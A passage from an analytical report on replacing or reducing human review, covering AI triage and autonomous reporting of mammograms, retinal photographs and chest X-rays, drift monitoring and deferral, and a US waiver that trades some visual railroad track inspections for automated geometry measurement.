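| Not tagged normal | 1,600 scans, 24 cancers | 2,400 scans, 36 cancers |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 3.75 | 10 |
| After weighting | 7.5 | 7.5 |

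Without a correction, AI would seem to lower detection by more than half. Eisemann and colleagues used overlap weighting, which gives each scan a weight equal to its chance of having been in the other group. In the example, a normal-tagged scan counts as 0.2 if it was read with AI and 0.8 if it was read without. The other scans count as 0.6 with AI and 0.4 without. This gives both groups the same mix of scans, which removes the false difference.

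For the real data, they estimated these chances from the AI's tag and from which radiologists read the scan. The correction raised detection with AI from 6.4 to 6.7 per 1,000 and lowered detection without AI from 6.0 to 5.7, which made the gain with AI 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Recalls were clearly more common with AI before the correction (44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4) and slightly less common after it (37.4 against 38.3).

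The correction only distinguishes scans tagged normal from all others, so it can't fully account for a reader who switched programs because of something visible in the image. As a check, the researchers repeated the analysis with a placebo in place of the AI, which should have produced no difference. The difference was 0.8%, which is reassuring, but the confidence interval ran from −9.9% to 11.6%. A remaining bias of several percentage points is therefore possible, which makes the size of PRAIM's gain less certain than MASAI's.

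### Where the extra cancers came from

The two studies gave readers different information at different times.

| | MASAI | PRAIM |
|---|---|---|
| Human readers | One for scores 1–9, two for 10 | Two for every scan |
| Shown before the reader judges | The score | Any "normal" tag |
| Shown after a first look | Marks on scans scoring 8–10 | An alert if the reader passed a highly suspicious scan |
| What the reader can do | Disregard the score and marks, or call a consensus meeting | Disregard the tag, reject the alert, or avoid the AI software |

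In both studies, radiologists made the final decision on every recall. Letting the AI clear scans by itself would raise separate questions of safety and certification.

Triage reduced the reading work in MASAI, but it probably doesn't explain the extra cancers found, because removing a second reader removes a chance to find a cancer. The scores may have made readers more alert when a scan scored 10, and the marks may have pointed them to cancers they had overlooked. The AI group got the scores, the marks and the change in readers together, so the trial can't separate their effects.

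In a smaller Spanish study that Hernström and colleagues describe, AI supported both readers of every scan, so it saved no readings. Detection rose from 5.7 to 8.1 per 1,000, which Hernström and colleagues consider similar to MASAI's gain among women of the same age. This suggests that seeing the AI's information while reading matters more than the number of readers, although the Spanish researchers compared their results with those of earlier patients rather than a randomised group.

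AI seems to bring smaller gains when radiologists first read the scans without seeing its results. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, radiologists judged scans without the AI's results, and the software could send a scan to the consensus meeting even if they had passed it (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, 2026). Hernström and colleagues report gains of 4% to 5% in that study and a Hungarian one. The studies also used different software, so when radiologists see the AI's results may not fully explain the smaller gains.

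The 204 cancers found after alerts in PRAIM amount to 0.8 per 1,000 women. The total adjusted gain was 1.0 per 1,000, so the alerts could account for most of it, even if a second reader would have found some of those cancers anyway.

### Whether the extra cancers needed finding

Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never cause symptoms. Finding one is called overdiagnosis, and it can lead to surgery and other treatment the woman doesn't need. Doctors usually can't tell which cancers are harmless, so researchers look for signs of overdiagnosis in the types of cancer found and in later screening rounds.

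MASAI's two groups were randomised, so they should have developed almost the same number of cancers. Doctors found about 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other during screening and the following two years. Some of the 65 extra cancers were probably ones that the next screening round would have found, and others may be overdiagnoses. Chance may also have contributed. If AI mostly finds cancers earlier, the AI group should have fewer left to find at the next screening.

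The types of cancer found in MASAI are fairly encouraging. Of the 76 extra cancers found at screening, 53 were invasive, meaning they had begun to spread into surrounding tissue. The AI group had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with 6 in the other group. The other 23 extra cancers were in situ, still confined to where they started, and none were the low-grade kind most likely to be harmless. However, 33 of the 53 extra invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. The European position paper says that the extra cancers suggest "a genuine clinical benefit rather than overdiagnosis", but that conclusion seems premature before the results of later screening rounds.

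PRAIM's results are more concerning. Detection of ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells confined to the milk ducts, rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, which was more than half of the total increase in detection. Detection of invasive cancers rose only from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, which was not statistically significant. Detection of the most aggressive grade of invasive cancer was 29% lower with AI (95% confidence interval 1% to 48%). With so many subgroups, this may well be chance, but it would be a serious drawback if other studies found it too.

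### One product in one programme

MASAI tested one version of one AI system on images from one manufacturer's machines. Mostly experienced radiologists at a single centre read all the scans. They recalled only about 2% of women, roughly half the German rate. Less experienced readers, or readers used to recalling more women, might respond differently to the same AI scores.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a January 2026 study from Norway, compared the version of Transpara used in the trial (1.7) with a newer one (2.1). The share of screen-detected cancers with a score of 10 rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. For interval cancers, the share stayed at about 45%. With the newer version, two radiologists would therefore read more of the scans with cancers that radiologists can already find, but only one would still read most of the scans with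 interval cancers.

A threshold that works in one programme may also divide scans differently in another. Transpara's makers calibrated it to give each score to about a tenth of scans, but among the first women in MASAI, 21% scored 1 and only 7% scored 10. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a study of Google's mammography AI in the British National Health Service (NHS), reports a similar problem. On past scans, the AI had higher sensitivity than the first human reader (54.1% against 43.7%) and flagged a quarter of the interval cancers. When the researchers ran it on 9,266 new cases without letting it affect care, its scores were distributed differently and the threshold needed recalibration. With AI triage, such a shift changes how many scans get a second reader. If scores drift downwards, more cancers get only one reader, but the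 change may look like an improvement because the workload falls.

Researchers are also studying triage for tomosynthesis, or three-dimensional mammography. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a Norwegian analysis of 30,724 past examinations in which triage could have cut human reading by about 70% while missing 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Removing the second reading of every scan would save only half the work, so a 70% saving would mean that no person reads some scans. The analysis couldn't show how radiologists would behave if they saw the AI's scores.

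### The EDITH trial

A much larger randomised trial, EDITH, began recruiting in Cambridge in November 2026. It will include nearly 700,000 women at 30 British sites over three years and test whether most scans need only one specialist, according to NHS England's *First women join world-leading AI-assisted NHS breast screening trial*. The researchers have tested four AI systems for accuracy, according to LBC's *NHS invites first women to breast cancer screening using AI*, so the results should depend less on a single product.

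dpa-AFX's *NHS Launches Major Trial To Find If AI Can Diagnose Breast Cancer* reports that the EDITH trial has three groups, one with ordinary double reading and two with AI assistance. In the AI groups, one expert checks scans with a low likelihood of cancer and two check scans with a high likelihood. unwire.hk's *英啟動全球最大 AI 乳癌普查試驗 測試多數影像改由一名專科覆核* (2026) adds that AI rates the scans before the experts do in one group and checks them afterwards in another, but dpa-AFX says the experts give the first rating. If unwire.hk is right, EDITH will compare early and late AI advice by random assignment, which neither MASAI nor PRAIM did.

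British women wait three years between screenings, compared with two years or less in Sweden, so more interval cancers have time to appear. Any difference between the trial's groups will therefore be easier to detect, but the full count of interval cancers among the last women to join won't be available until about 2032. More than a fifth of Britain's breast radiologists are due to retire by 2030, according to the Royal College of Radiologists, so hospitals may have to decide about single reading before they know from the trial whether it is safe in Britain.

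## Scans reported as normal with no human reader

A radiologist read every mammogram in the Swedish and German studies, even those the AI rated harmless. Autonomous reporting removes the human reader for some scans, so nobody can overrule a wrong result. Companies are now authorised to sell such systems for retinal photographs, chest X-rays and, since September 2026, screening mammograms. Hospitals and clinics have been much slower to let the software report scans alone.

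### Eye screening in primary care

Diabetic retinopathy, damage to the small blood vessels of the retina caused by diabetes, can lead to blindness. In April 2018, the US medical regulator, the FDA, authorised an AI system called IDx-DR to detect it. According to the trade magazine CLP, IDx-DR was the first device to give a screening decision without a clinician also interpreting the image.

Lee (2018) describes the procedure for the American Academy of Ophthalmology. Staff in a primary care office photograph the retina and upload the pictures. The software then reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or that the result is negative and the patient should come back in 12 months.

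The FDA based its decision on *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, which enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy. To determine who had disease, certified photographers took wider, stereoscopic pictures and cross-sectional scans of each retina, and a specialist centre in Wisconsin graded them. The test was demanding because the specialists could find disease that didn't show on the AI's photographs.

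The AI had a sensitivity of 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and a specificity of 90.7%, both above their targets of 85% and 82.5%. About 24% of the participants had more than mild retinopathy. At these rates, roughly one in 24 people with a negative result would have more than mild retinopathy.

A cancer screening programme could not accept so many misses, but retinopathy usually worsens slowly, and a missed case may be caught if the patient returns after a year. An FDA official quoted by CLP said that about half of people with diabetes don't see an eye doctor every year, so without the AI, many of the patients it examines would have had no examination.

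Wolf, Channa and colleagues (2024) tested this benefit in a randomised trial, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth*, and reported that more young people got screening and follow-up with the AI. Their affiliations include Digital Diagnostics, which makes IDx-DR. Companies are also involved in much of the newer research. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) report three studies of a rival system, AEYE-DS, in over 1,200 patients. Several of the researchers work for the system's maker.

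Estimates of use depend on whether one counts clinics or patients. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* cites the manufacturer's figure of more than 1,000 clinics with IDx-DR. *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema* cites an American analysis in which fewer than 5% of patients with diabetes had AI-based screening between 2019 and 2023. Both can be true, since a clinic may own the system but seldom use it. The manufacturer accepts contractual liability for the results, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional.

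### Which chest X-rays an AI could clear

Chest X-rays are harder to automate because they can show dozens of conditions, and many of the patients who get them are ill. The Lithuanian company Oxipit makes ChestLink, which writes reports for X-rays that it rates as normal with high confidence. According to AuntMinnie, ChestLink received a CE mark in March 2022, which allows its sale in the European Union.

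Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, looked for a safe operating threshold. They collected X-rays of 1,961 patients taken at four Danish hospitals during 12 days in January 2020. Two chest radiologists, who didn't see the AI's output, judged that 1,231 had a notable finding and 730 did not. The researchers adapted a commercial AI tool to score each X-ray, which was outside its approved use, and calculated what it could clear at different thresholds. The last column is calculated from the sensitivity.

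| Sensitivity | Normal X-rays cleared | Abnormal X-rays cleared by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 of 730 (24.5%) | About 1 of 1,231 |
| 99.0% | 344 of 730 (47.1%) | About 12 of 1,231 |
| 98.0% | 385 of 730 (52.7%) | About 25 of 1,231 |

Lowering the sensitivity from 99.9% to 99.0% clears 165 more normal X-rays but adds about 11 mistakes. Lowering it further to 98.0% is a much worse trade-off, because it clears only 41 more normal X-rays and adds about 12 more mistakes.

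The AI's mistakes were also more serious than the radiologists'. The original radiology reports had missed 158 abnormal X-rays, a sensitivity of 87.2%. When Plesner and colleagues set the AI to miss the same number, 27 of its misses were critical, compared with 14 in the reports. The radiologist who graded the misses didn't know whether each came from the AI or a report. In RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), Plesner suggests that radiologists do better because they take the patient's situation into account. An AI therefore has to be more sensitive than a radiologist to be equally safe. In Plesner's study, once the AI's sensitivity reached 95.4%, its critical misses were no more frequent than those in the reports.

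### A year of X-rays from five British hospital sites

Plesner called for a prospective test before widespread use. *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs* (Storey, Chung and colleagues, 2026) came closer to one with a silent trial, in which the software analyses new scans without affecting anyone's care. Over 12 months, the software, Annalise, classified 12,422 of 63,083 chest X-rays (20%) as normal. It would have cleared about 35% of the X-rays that radiologists considered normal.

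The AI's results were compared with the radiologists' ordinary reports, which language-processing software sorted into normal and abnormal. Experts then reviewed the cases where the AI and the report disagreed. They excluded 412 where the language software had misclassified the report, and found 31 clinically significant misses by the AI, mostly subtle or overlapping lesions.

Storey and colleagues report a miss rate of 0.05%, or 31 of the 63,083 X-rays. But radiologists would still read 80% of the X-rays. Among those the AI would have cleared, the miss rate is 0.25%, or one in 400.

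The experts' review couldn't reveal lesions that both the AI and the radiologist had missed. There may be many, because routine reports identified only 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays in *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, a 2023 study by the same Danish group. The true number of significant misses in the British trial is therefore probably higher than 31. However, a patient whose lesion the radiologist also missed would lose nothing if the radiologist stopped reading, so the 31 misses that the radiologist caught are more relevant to a hospital deciding whether to remove the human reader.

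The 2023 study checked ChestLink's results against the opinion of two chest radiologists. ChestLink flagged 1,090 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays, including 616 of the 617 critical ones, but cleared only 28% of the normal ones, or 7.8% of all the X-rays. AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting* describes a larger British test that used 82,761 clinical reports. ChestLink cleared 9,821 of the X-rays that clinicians had reported as normal, or 26.5%. It also cleared 426 that clinicians had reported as abnormal, and 15 of these disagreements were clinically significant.

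Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, conclude from 11 studies that autonomous systems are ready for clinical practice. Only two of the studies were prospective, and the share of X-rays cleared (reported as normal by AI alone) ranged from 15.0% to 99.8%. The highest figure came from an Indian study in which the AI missed a third of the abnormal X-rays. Only 0.3% of the X-rays were abnormal, so one in 1,000 of those cleared was a mistake. A low error rate among cleared scans can therefore reflect how few scans were abnormal rather than how well the AI detects abnormalities.

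In the most favourable study in the review (Vasilev et al.), the AI missed 290 of about 260,000 abnormal X-rays and raised no false alarms on 315,201 normal ones. No other study came close to that combination on such a large sample, so independent confirmation would be valuable.

### Certified but still checked

Leiden University Medical Centre in the Netherlands has worked with Oxipit since 2018. In a case study on its website, Oxipit reports that ChestLink could clear 15% to 20% of about 20,000 chest X-rays there with 99.9% sensitivity. ChestLink has permission to work without a reader, but the hospital "has not yet transitioned to fully autonomous reporting" because a physician has to validate the results. The hospital uses ChestLink to sort its worklist.

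In *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain that Britain's regulations on medical radiation currently prohibit autonomous reporting because a human must sign the final report. They support careful adoption if the law changes, but describe drawbacks that accuracy figures don't measure. Radiologists who see only difficult X-rays may tire faster and lose their sense of what a normal one looks like. Trainees also need to see normal X-rays to learn to recognise when nothing is wrong.

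### The argument among radiologists

Two American radiologists debated the question at the RSNA annual meeting in December 2025. Klenske reported in the meeting's daily newspaper that one of them, Warren Gefter, called totally autonomous reading of all chest X-rays "a pipe dream for the foreseeable future". Gefter said AI lacks the reasoning and understanding of context needed for complex cases, and he would rather have it draft reports and bring together clinical data and earlier scans.

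Saurabh Jha replied that doctors now use chest X-rays mostly to manage known disease or check that a tube is in the right place, which doesn't require a radiologist. He also asked what the AI was for if someone had to check every image.

Jha's point about redundant checking is strong. Earlier experiments found that seeing an AI's predictions often doesn't make radiologists more accurate, and a hospital saves little time if radiologists still read every scan. His claim that chest X-rays no longer serve for diagnosis is much weaker. Nash and colleagues describe a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal. A report containing only the word "normal" could falsely reassure the patient's doctor.

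Gefter's objection applies mainly to AI that reads every X-ray. Using AI to clear only the easiest fifth is a smaller step, and leaves the complex cases to radiologists as long as the AI identifies them as complex.

RSNA's *AI and Chest X-Rays* reports an informal poll in which 68.4% of respondents sided with Gefter. It also quotes Eun Kyoung Hong, a chest radiologist at Stanford, who estimates that 15% to 20% of AI-generated reports contain unsupported statements. Her estimate is for generative models that write whole reports, so it doesn't apply to a classifier that only separates normal X-rays from the rest. She is also concerned that nobody has settled who is responsible when an AI misses something, which is a problem for both kinds of system.

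*Hospitals consider replacing some radiologists with AI* (Semafor, 2026) reports that the head of New York's public hospitals said they could replace "a great deal of radiologists" if regulations allowed it. *America's Largest Hospital System Ready to Start Replacing Radiologists With AI* (Futurism) quotes Mohammed Suhail, a San Diego radiologist, as saying that AI-only reading would immediately harm and kill patients. Neither man cited a trial of autonomous reporting in these articles.

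### When skipping the reader costs less

A hospital can compare the expected cost of having a human read a scan with that of reporting it as normal unread. Let p be the chance of disease in scans with a given AI score. Among these scans, a reader finds a share s of the diseased cases and raises a false alarm on a share f of the healthy ones. A miss costs M, a false alarm costs F and reading the scan costs r.

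If nobody reads the scan, the only cost is a possible miss:

cost of clearing = p·M

If someone reads it, the hospital pays for the reading, for the disease that the reader still misses and for any false alarm:

cost of reading = r + p·(1 − s)·M + (1 − p)·f·F

Clearing is cheaper when the first total is smaller than the second. Subtracting p·(1 − s)·M from both leaves

p·s·M < r + (1 − p)·f·F

The left side is the harm that the reader would prevent. The right side is what the reader costs in time and false alarms.

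Suppose we assign a loss of 1 to a reading, 20 to a false alarm and 10,000 to a miss. On low-scoring scans, the reader finds 30% of the diseased cases and raises a false alarm on 1% of the healthy ones. The 30% is low because disease that the AI rates as unlikely is often hard for people to see too.

| Chance of disease | Harm the reader prevents | Cost of the reader | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|
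| 1 in 5,000 (p = 0.0002) | 0.6 | 1.2 | Clear the scan |
| 1 in 1,000 (p = 0.001) | 3.0 | 1.2 | Read the scan |

The two options cost the same at about one in 2,500. If the reader found 80% of the diseased cases instead of 30%, that point would fall to about one in 6,700, and even the scan in the first row would be worth reading.

The rule has to hold at each score, not just on average. Cleared scans with an average risk of one in 5,000 may include some near the threshold with a risk of one in 1,000, and a radiologist should read those. *Triage with AI*, a 2025 preprint, argues that it is still unclear how hospitals should choose such a threshold, and proposes a method using 114,229 mammograms.

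Hospitals rarely know p and s separately, but they can measure p·s, which is how often a reader finds disease in such scans. In the Swedish mammography trial, single readers found 6 cancers among 30,464 scans with the lowest scores, or about one in 5,100. At the invented costs, each of these readings would prevent about 2 units of harm and cost 1.2, so they would be worth doing unless a missed cancer cost less than about 6,000 times as much as a reading.

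The same calculation is much less favourable to clearing chest X-rays at the British trial's threshold. In that trial, radiologists caught one significant miss for every 400 X-rays that the AI would have cleared. Assuming the same reading and false-alarm costs, reading those X-rays would be worthwhile if preventing an average significant miss were worth more than about 480 readings. A stricter threshold, such as Plesner's 99.9%, would clear fewer X-rays but reduce the harm.

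Automation bias can distort these measurements. If the low scores made the Swedish readers search less carefully, they found fewer cancers than they otherwise would have, and the measurements understate how useful an attentive reader would be. A hospital that wants to apply the rule should measure p·s with readers who don't know the score.

### Vara's certificate for mammograms

On 2 September 2026, the Berlin company Vara announced CE certification for what it calls autonomous triage. The AI may report screening mammograms as normal if it classifies them as clearly normal, and at least one radiologist reads every other scan. Vara says that no other breast AI in the world has permission to do this. The certificate covers organised screening of healthy women, but not women with symptoms.

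Vara's chief executive admits on the company's website that screening programmes "will not adopt autonomous triage in clinical practice tomorrow". The company expects the certificate to give guideline committees something to consider and to make more research possible. Any use depends on each country's guidelines.

Vara cites PRAIM, its large German study, as important evidence. Constantin (2026) points out in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone* that PRAIM tested a different mode, in which two radiologists read every scan. Those readers found 45 cancers among about 262,000 scans that the software tagged as normal, or one in 5,800. The study can't show what happens when nobody reads those scans, and Vara may use a different threshold for autonomous triage. Constantin also noticed that the company gives inconsistent figures for its share of German screening,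 with more than 60% in the chief executive's post and more than 50% in the press release.

More direct evidence comes from a Spanish trial of a rival product, Transpara. *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms*, by Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, describes two ways of evaluating the scans of 31,301 women. One was ordinary double reading. In the other, scans with a low AI score counted as needing no radiologist, and two radiologists with AI support read the rest. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) calls it a paired non-inferiority trial because both strategies covered the same women, which makes the comparison precise. Readers therefore still had a chance to catch cancers that the AI would have cleared, as they should in a first test.

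### How Vara watches for drift

An AI that has passed its trial can still lose accuracy through drift, when scanners, patients or, as Nash and colleagues add, diagnostic criteria change. Normally a radiologist might notice the software starting to make strange mistakes. With autonomous reporting, nobody sees the cleared scans, and hospitals lose the usual audits that compare different readers' verdicts.

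Vara's monitoring system, ATMON, sets an operating threshold for each site because the same AI can give different scores to images from different machines. RSNA's *Semiautonomous Deep Learning Breast Cancer Rule-out System for Screening Mammography*, which describes another AI for clearing mammograms, also suggests considering separate thresholds for each site and scanner. For example, in the British test of Google's mammography AI, the threshold needed recalibration on new cases.

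ATMON then tracks equipment changes, system health, daily performance signals, and the rates of recall and cancer detection. If any of these moves outside set limits, the site returns to full human reading. TechRepublic's *AI Can Now Clear Some Mammograms Without a Radiologist's Review* (2026) reports that this can happen automatically. Vara's announcements don't specify the limits or how long ATMON takes to detect a problem. The company also presents ATMON as the oversight that the EU's AI Act will require, but this legal claim doesn't show that ATMON finds faults in time.

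### What monitoring could detect, and how soon

Some problems would show up almost immediately, while others might never show up. The times below are rough statistical estimates for a hypothetical site that screens 2,000 women a month, clears half the scans and finds 12 cancers. They assume a system that compares each signal with its known normal level.

| What changes | Signal | Time to detect it |
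|---|---|---|
| The site installs a new X-ray machine | Equipment record | The same day |
| The AI clears 60% of scans instead of 50% | Daily counts | Within a week |
| Cancer detection falls by 20% | Cancers found | About 15 months |
| The AI starts to clear 3% of the cancers that readers would have found | Cancers found | About 60 years |

The error in the last row matters most, but the monthly number of cancers is almost useless for detecting it. The error would lower the average from 12 to about 11.6, while chance alone often moves the monthly number by three or four.

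Combining data from many sites would help. Vara says its customers do more than 250,000 screenings a month. If they all used autonomous triage and the same fault affected every site, for example after a software update, the 60 years would shrink to about six months. If the fault affected only one site, data from the other sites would mask it.

Cancers that the AI missed may eventually appear as interval cancers or at the next screening, often a year or two later. Someone then has to link the diagnosis to the old scan and decide whether a reader would have seen the cancer on it. By then, the AI may have cleared tens of thousands more scans. The daily signals are therefore essential, but they can show only that the images or scores have changed, not that the AI has missed a cancer.

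Daily counts of cleared scans can also stay stable while the AI gets worse. If the women at a site become older and more of them have cancer, a threshold that always clears half of the scans could miss more cancers without changing the count.

Nash and colleagues propose that radiologists re-read a random sample of the cleared scans. This works better for chest X-rays than for mammograms. At the British trial's miss rate, a hospital that cleared 1,000 X-rays a month and re-read 50 of them would find a significant miss about every eight months. If it re-read 50 mammograms a month, at one detectable cancer per 5,000 cleared scans, it would find a missed cancer about every eight years.

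It might be quicker to check the AI's scores for cancers that radiologists do find. If more of these scores start to fall just above the clearing threshold, other cancers are probably scoring just below it. A site could see this within months, though a dozen cancers a month is a small sample.

A return to full reading also has to work in practice. Vara's announcements don't describe what happens to scans that the AI cleared in the days or months before an alarm. A careful hospital would have radiologists read them, but it would need to know when the fault began. A site that has reduced its staff because the AI handles half the scans also can't start reading all of them at once, so the fallback requires spare capacity, which reduces the savings.

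### Learning when to hand a case to a human

A single clearing threshold uses only the AI's score, while learned deferral also uses data on how well human readers perform. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023), many of them at Google, developed one such deferral system, CoDoC, described in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral to clinicians*.

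CoDoC works on top of an existing AI and never sees the images. It needs three facts about each past case: the AI's score, the clinician's verdict and the true diagnosis. From these, it learns in which ranges of scores the AI has been more reliable than clinicians and in which it has been less so. For a new case, it accepts the AI's verdict in the first kind of range and defers to a clinician in the second. An invented example shows the result:

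| AI score | AI was right | Clinicians were right | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 99.8% | 99.0% | The AI |
| 0.1 to 0.8 | 71% | 86% | A clinician |
| 0.8 to 1 | 95% | 91% | The AI |

CoDoC may also let the AI declare a scan abnormal, unlike a system that only clears normal scans. If clinicians were more accurate than the AI on scans with high scores, CoDoC would leave those cases to them. A fuller version would also weigh misses and false alarms differently, as the expected-cost rule does.

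On stored British mammograms with known outcomes, CoDoC produced 25% fewer false alarms than double reading at the same rate of missed cancers, and clinicians had 66% less work. The clinicians had read these scans as part of an ordinary workload, rather than reading only the cases that were difficult for an AI.

Researchers at Vara had already tested a simpler way of dividing cases, in which the AI picked out normal mammograms and could alert radiologists to suspicious ones. AuntMinnie's *Radiologists and AI* describes their dataset of almost 1.2 million mammograms from German screening. The AI and radiologists together performed better than radiologists alone. At the time, the researchers stressed that this approach reduced work "without discarding the final oversight of the radiologists". The new certificate removes that oversight for clearly normal scans.

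Agarwal and colleagues' plan for assigning chest X-rays also supports dividing cases, although it too was calculated from recorded answers.

Learned deferral can also become outdated over time, because it depends on the accuracy of both the AI and the radiologists, and either can change. A new scanner may alter the AI's scores, and radiologists may improve, tire or lose skill once they see only the deferred cases. To keep the division of cases up to date, a hospital has to know how a radiologist would have judged the cases that now go to the AI. It can learn this only by continuing to send some of them to a radiologist who doesn't know the AI's result.

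## Railway track: automated measurement in place of some human inspections

On American railroads, machines measure the position of the rails and people look for the other faults. This divides the work by type of fault, whereas hospitals that let an AI clear scans divide it by the AI's score. Since the spring of 2026, a federal waiver has let railroads cut the required human inspections of busy track from two a week to one, provided that machines measure the track at least once a month.

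### How people and machines inspect track

In a visual inspection, a qualified inspector walks along the track or drives over it in a vehicle with rail wheels. The inspector looks for worn ties (the beams under the rails), loose fastenings, cracked joints, poor drainage and other visible faults. US rules generally require visual inspections twice a week on busy lines and lines with passenger trains, and once a week on slower, quieter lines.

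Machines measure track geometry, which covers the distance between the rails (the gauge), how straight they run, any dips and humps, and the height of one rail relative to the other. *Statement for the Record* (Jefferies, 2026), Senate testimony by the head of the Association of American Railroads (AAR), describes ODIN, a system that the freight railroad BNSF mounts on its locomotives. ODIN's lasers measure the track every foot while the locomotive pulls an ordinary freight train.

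This equipment relies almost entirely on measurement rather than learned image recognition. The software compares each reading with a legal limit, so it needs no training on pictures of faults. The Federal Railroad Administration said in *Automated Track Inspection Technologies* (2023), a report to Congress, that all the railroads' test programmes used optical and inertial sensors to measure track geometry.

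Some railroads also use AI that recognises faults in images. BNSF's THOR system photographs the rails from a measuring car and looks for broken rails and joint bars, the metal pieces that connect two lengths of rail. According to Jefferies, it found 1,900 defects on 160,000 miles of track in 2025, or a little over one per 100 miles. Union Pacific combines the two approaches by measuring the track with cameras and lasers and using AI software to search the measurements for signs of future trouble.

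The regulator wrote in 2023 that cameras, radar and other newer tools had not yet proved as accurate or reliable as visual inspections. The tools may have improved since, but the waiver still depends only on geometry measurement. Railroads can submit camera results as extra evidence.

### What the railroads requested and what they got

Gordon (2025), in *TGMS Waiver Petition*, asked on AAR's behalf to replace two visual inspections a week with two a month. On 5 December 2025, the Federal Railroad Administration (2025) allowed a reduction to one a week and set stricter conditions (docket FRA-2025-0059).

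| | Request | Waiver |
|---|---|---|
| Visual inspections | Two a month | One a week |
| Geometry measurement | Once a month | Once a month |
| Most geometry defects allowed per 100 miles tested | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Most severe geometry defects allowed per 100 miles tested | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Deadline for acting on a defect | 72 hours after the test | 24 hours after notification |
| Deadline for acting on a severe defect | 48 hours after the test | Immediately on notification |
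| Return to full visual inspection | After two months above either limit | The next inspection week |

Each track has a class that determines its speed limit. A defect is severe if the track would have to drop two or more classes to be legal again. Inspectors must still travel over each main track every two weeks, though the railroads had wanted to reduce this to once a month.

A qualified employee reviews everything the machine flags and can dismiss an obvious error, such as a sudden jump in gauge at a frog (the V-shaped piece where two rails cross). Every other reading outside the limits counts as a defect, and someone must verify it at the track. This is close to level 4 on Sheridan and Verplank's list, because the machine recommends and people act.

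The 24-hour deadline gives the railroad some flexibility. Gordon's deadlines would have started with the test, but the waiver's start only when the employee has validated the data. Validation must be prompt, but it has no fixed limit in hours. The railroad then has 24 hours to either complete the repair or lower the speed limit until the repair is done.

Railroads must send the regulator a report within the first five days of each month. It lists every inspection and defect, any track the machines missed, the reduction in visual inspections, and all derailments, with the cause of any that resulted from the track. Railroads must also report each derailment within 24 hours. The regulator publishes the monthly reports with its own analysis and can pause the waiver for any railroad, even one that meets every condition. After the first year, it will consider allowing fewer visual inspections.

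AAR had promised earlier detection of defects, fewer injuries to inspectors and more efficient operations. The regulator replied that it needed data to confirm all three, but made reporting on them optional. CSX, another large freight railroad, declined to report, according to *CSX-T Moves Forward with ATI Waiver Implementation* (2026) by BMWED, the track workers' union.

### A 92% drop in the pilots

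Six railroads ran test programmes between 2018 and November 2022, each lasting 18 to 32 months. Gordon reports that geometry defects on the affected track fell from 3.08 per 100 miles tested before the programmes and waivers to 0.24 while they were in effect. That 92% drop is in line with an AAR spokesman's claim, quoted by FreightWaves, that automated inspection has reduced geometry defects by 90% "in some cases".

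The petition doesn't state how long the earlier period was or how often the railroads measured the track during it. The frequency matters because the rate is the number of defects found per mile tested. If 3.08 new defects appear on every 100 miles of track in 13 weeks, and the railroad repairs every defect it finds, a machine that runs once every 13 weeks would find 3.08 defects per 100 miles, while one that runs every week would find about 0.24 on each run. Switching to weekly runs would therefore lower the rate by 92%, even though new defects appear as often as before.

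The track in this example would still be safer, because the machine would find a defect after an average of half a week instead of six and a half weeks. But the percentage can't show how much safer the railroad has become, because it describes only how many defects each run finds.

The pilots are weaker evidence for reducing visual inspections. CSX never did fewer than the required two a week, and the regulator says the same of several other railroads. The Federal Railroad Administration (2021) reported that no geometry-related derailments had occurred on any of the test routes, but this finding does not cover derailments caused by broken rails, failed fastenings or other faults that inspectors might have found.

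By October 2023, the regulator had concluded only that the programmes showed "potential safety benefits" from automated measurement. A working group set up to agree on new inspection rules met 11 times to review the results and closed in March 2024 without a consensus.

### The start of the waiver in 2026

Union Pacific began using the waiver on about 2,200 miles of track on 29 March, according to BMWED. BNSF followed on 5 April in its southern territory and planned to add the north on 5 July, for a total of about 23,900 miles. CSX told the regulator it would start on 1 July with 4,516 miles, including most of the busy corridor along Interstate 95. Norfolk Southern's coverage began on 2 August.

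CSX was already measuring its track often, and in April its machines tested 26,730 miles. If all of those miles were on the lines in its notice, the machines measured each mile about six times that month, while the waiver requires only one measurement. The waiver allows railroads to inspect less by eye. They have never needed permission to measure more, as *Transportation Labor Opposes Rail Industry's Dangerous Push to Weaken Track Inspections* (2025), a policy statement from the Transportation Trades Department, a union body, points out.

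Railroads can also choose how to group their lines when they calculate defect rates. Union Pacific has ten groups, averaging about 220 miles of track each. If a machine tests a group of that size once in a month, a single severe defect puts the group over the limit. CSX has one group for all its lines. At April's mileage, it could find 26 severe defects in a month and stay within the limit, even if all were on the same stretch of track.

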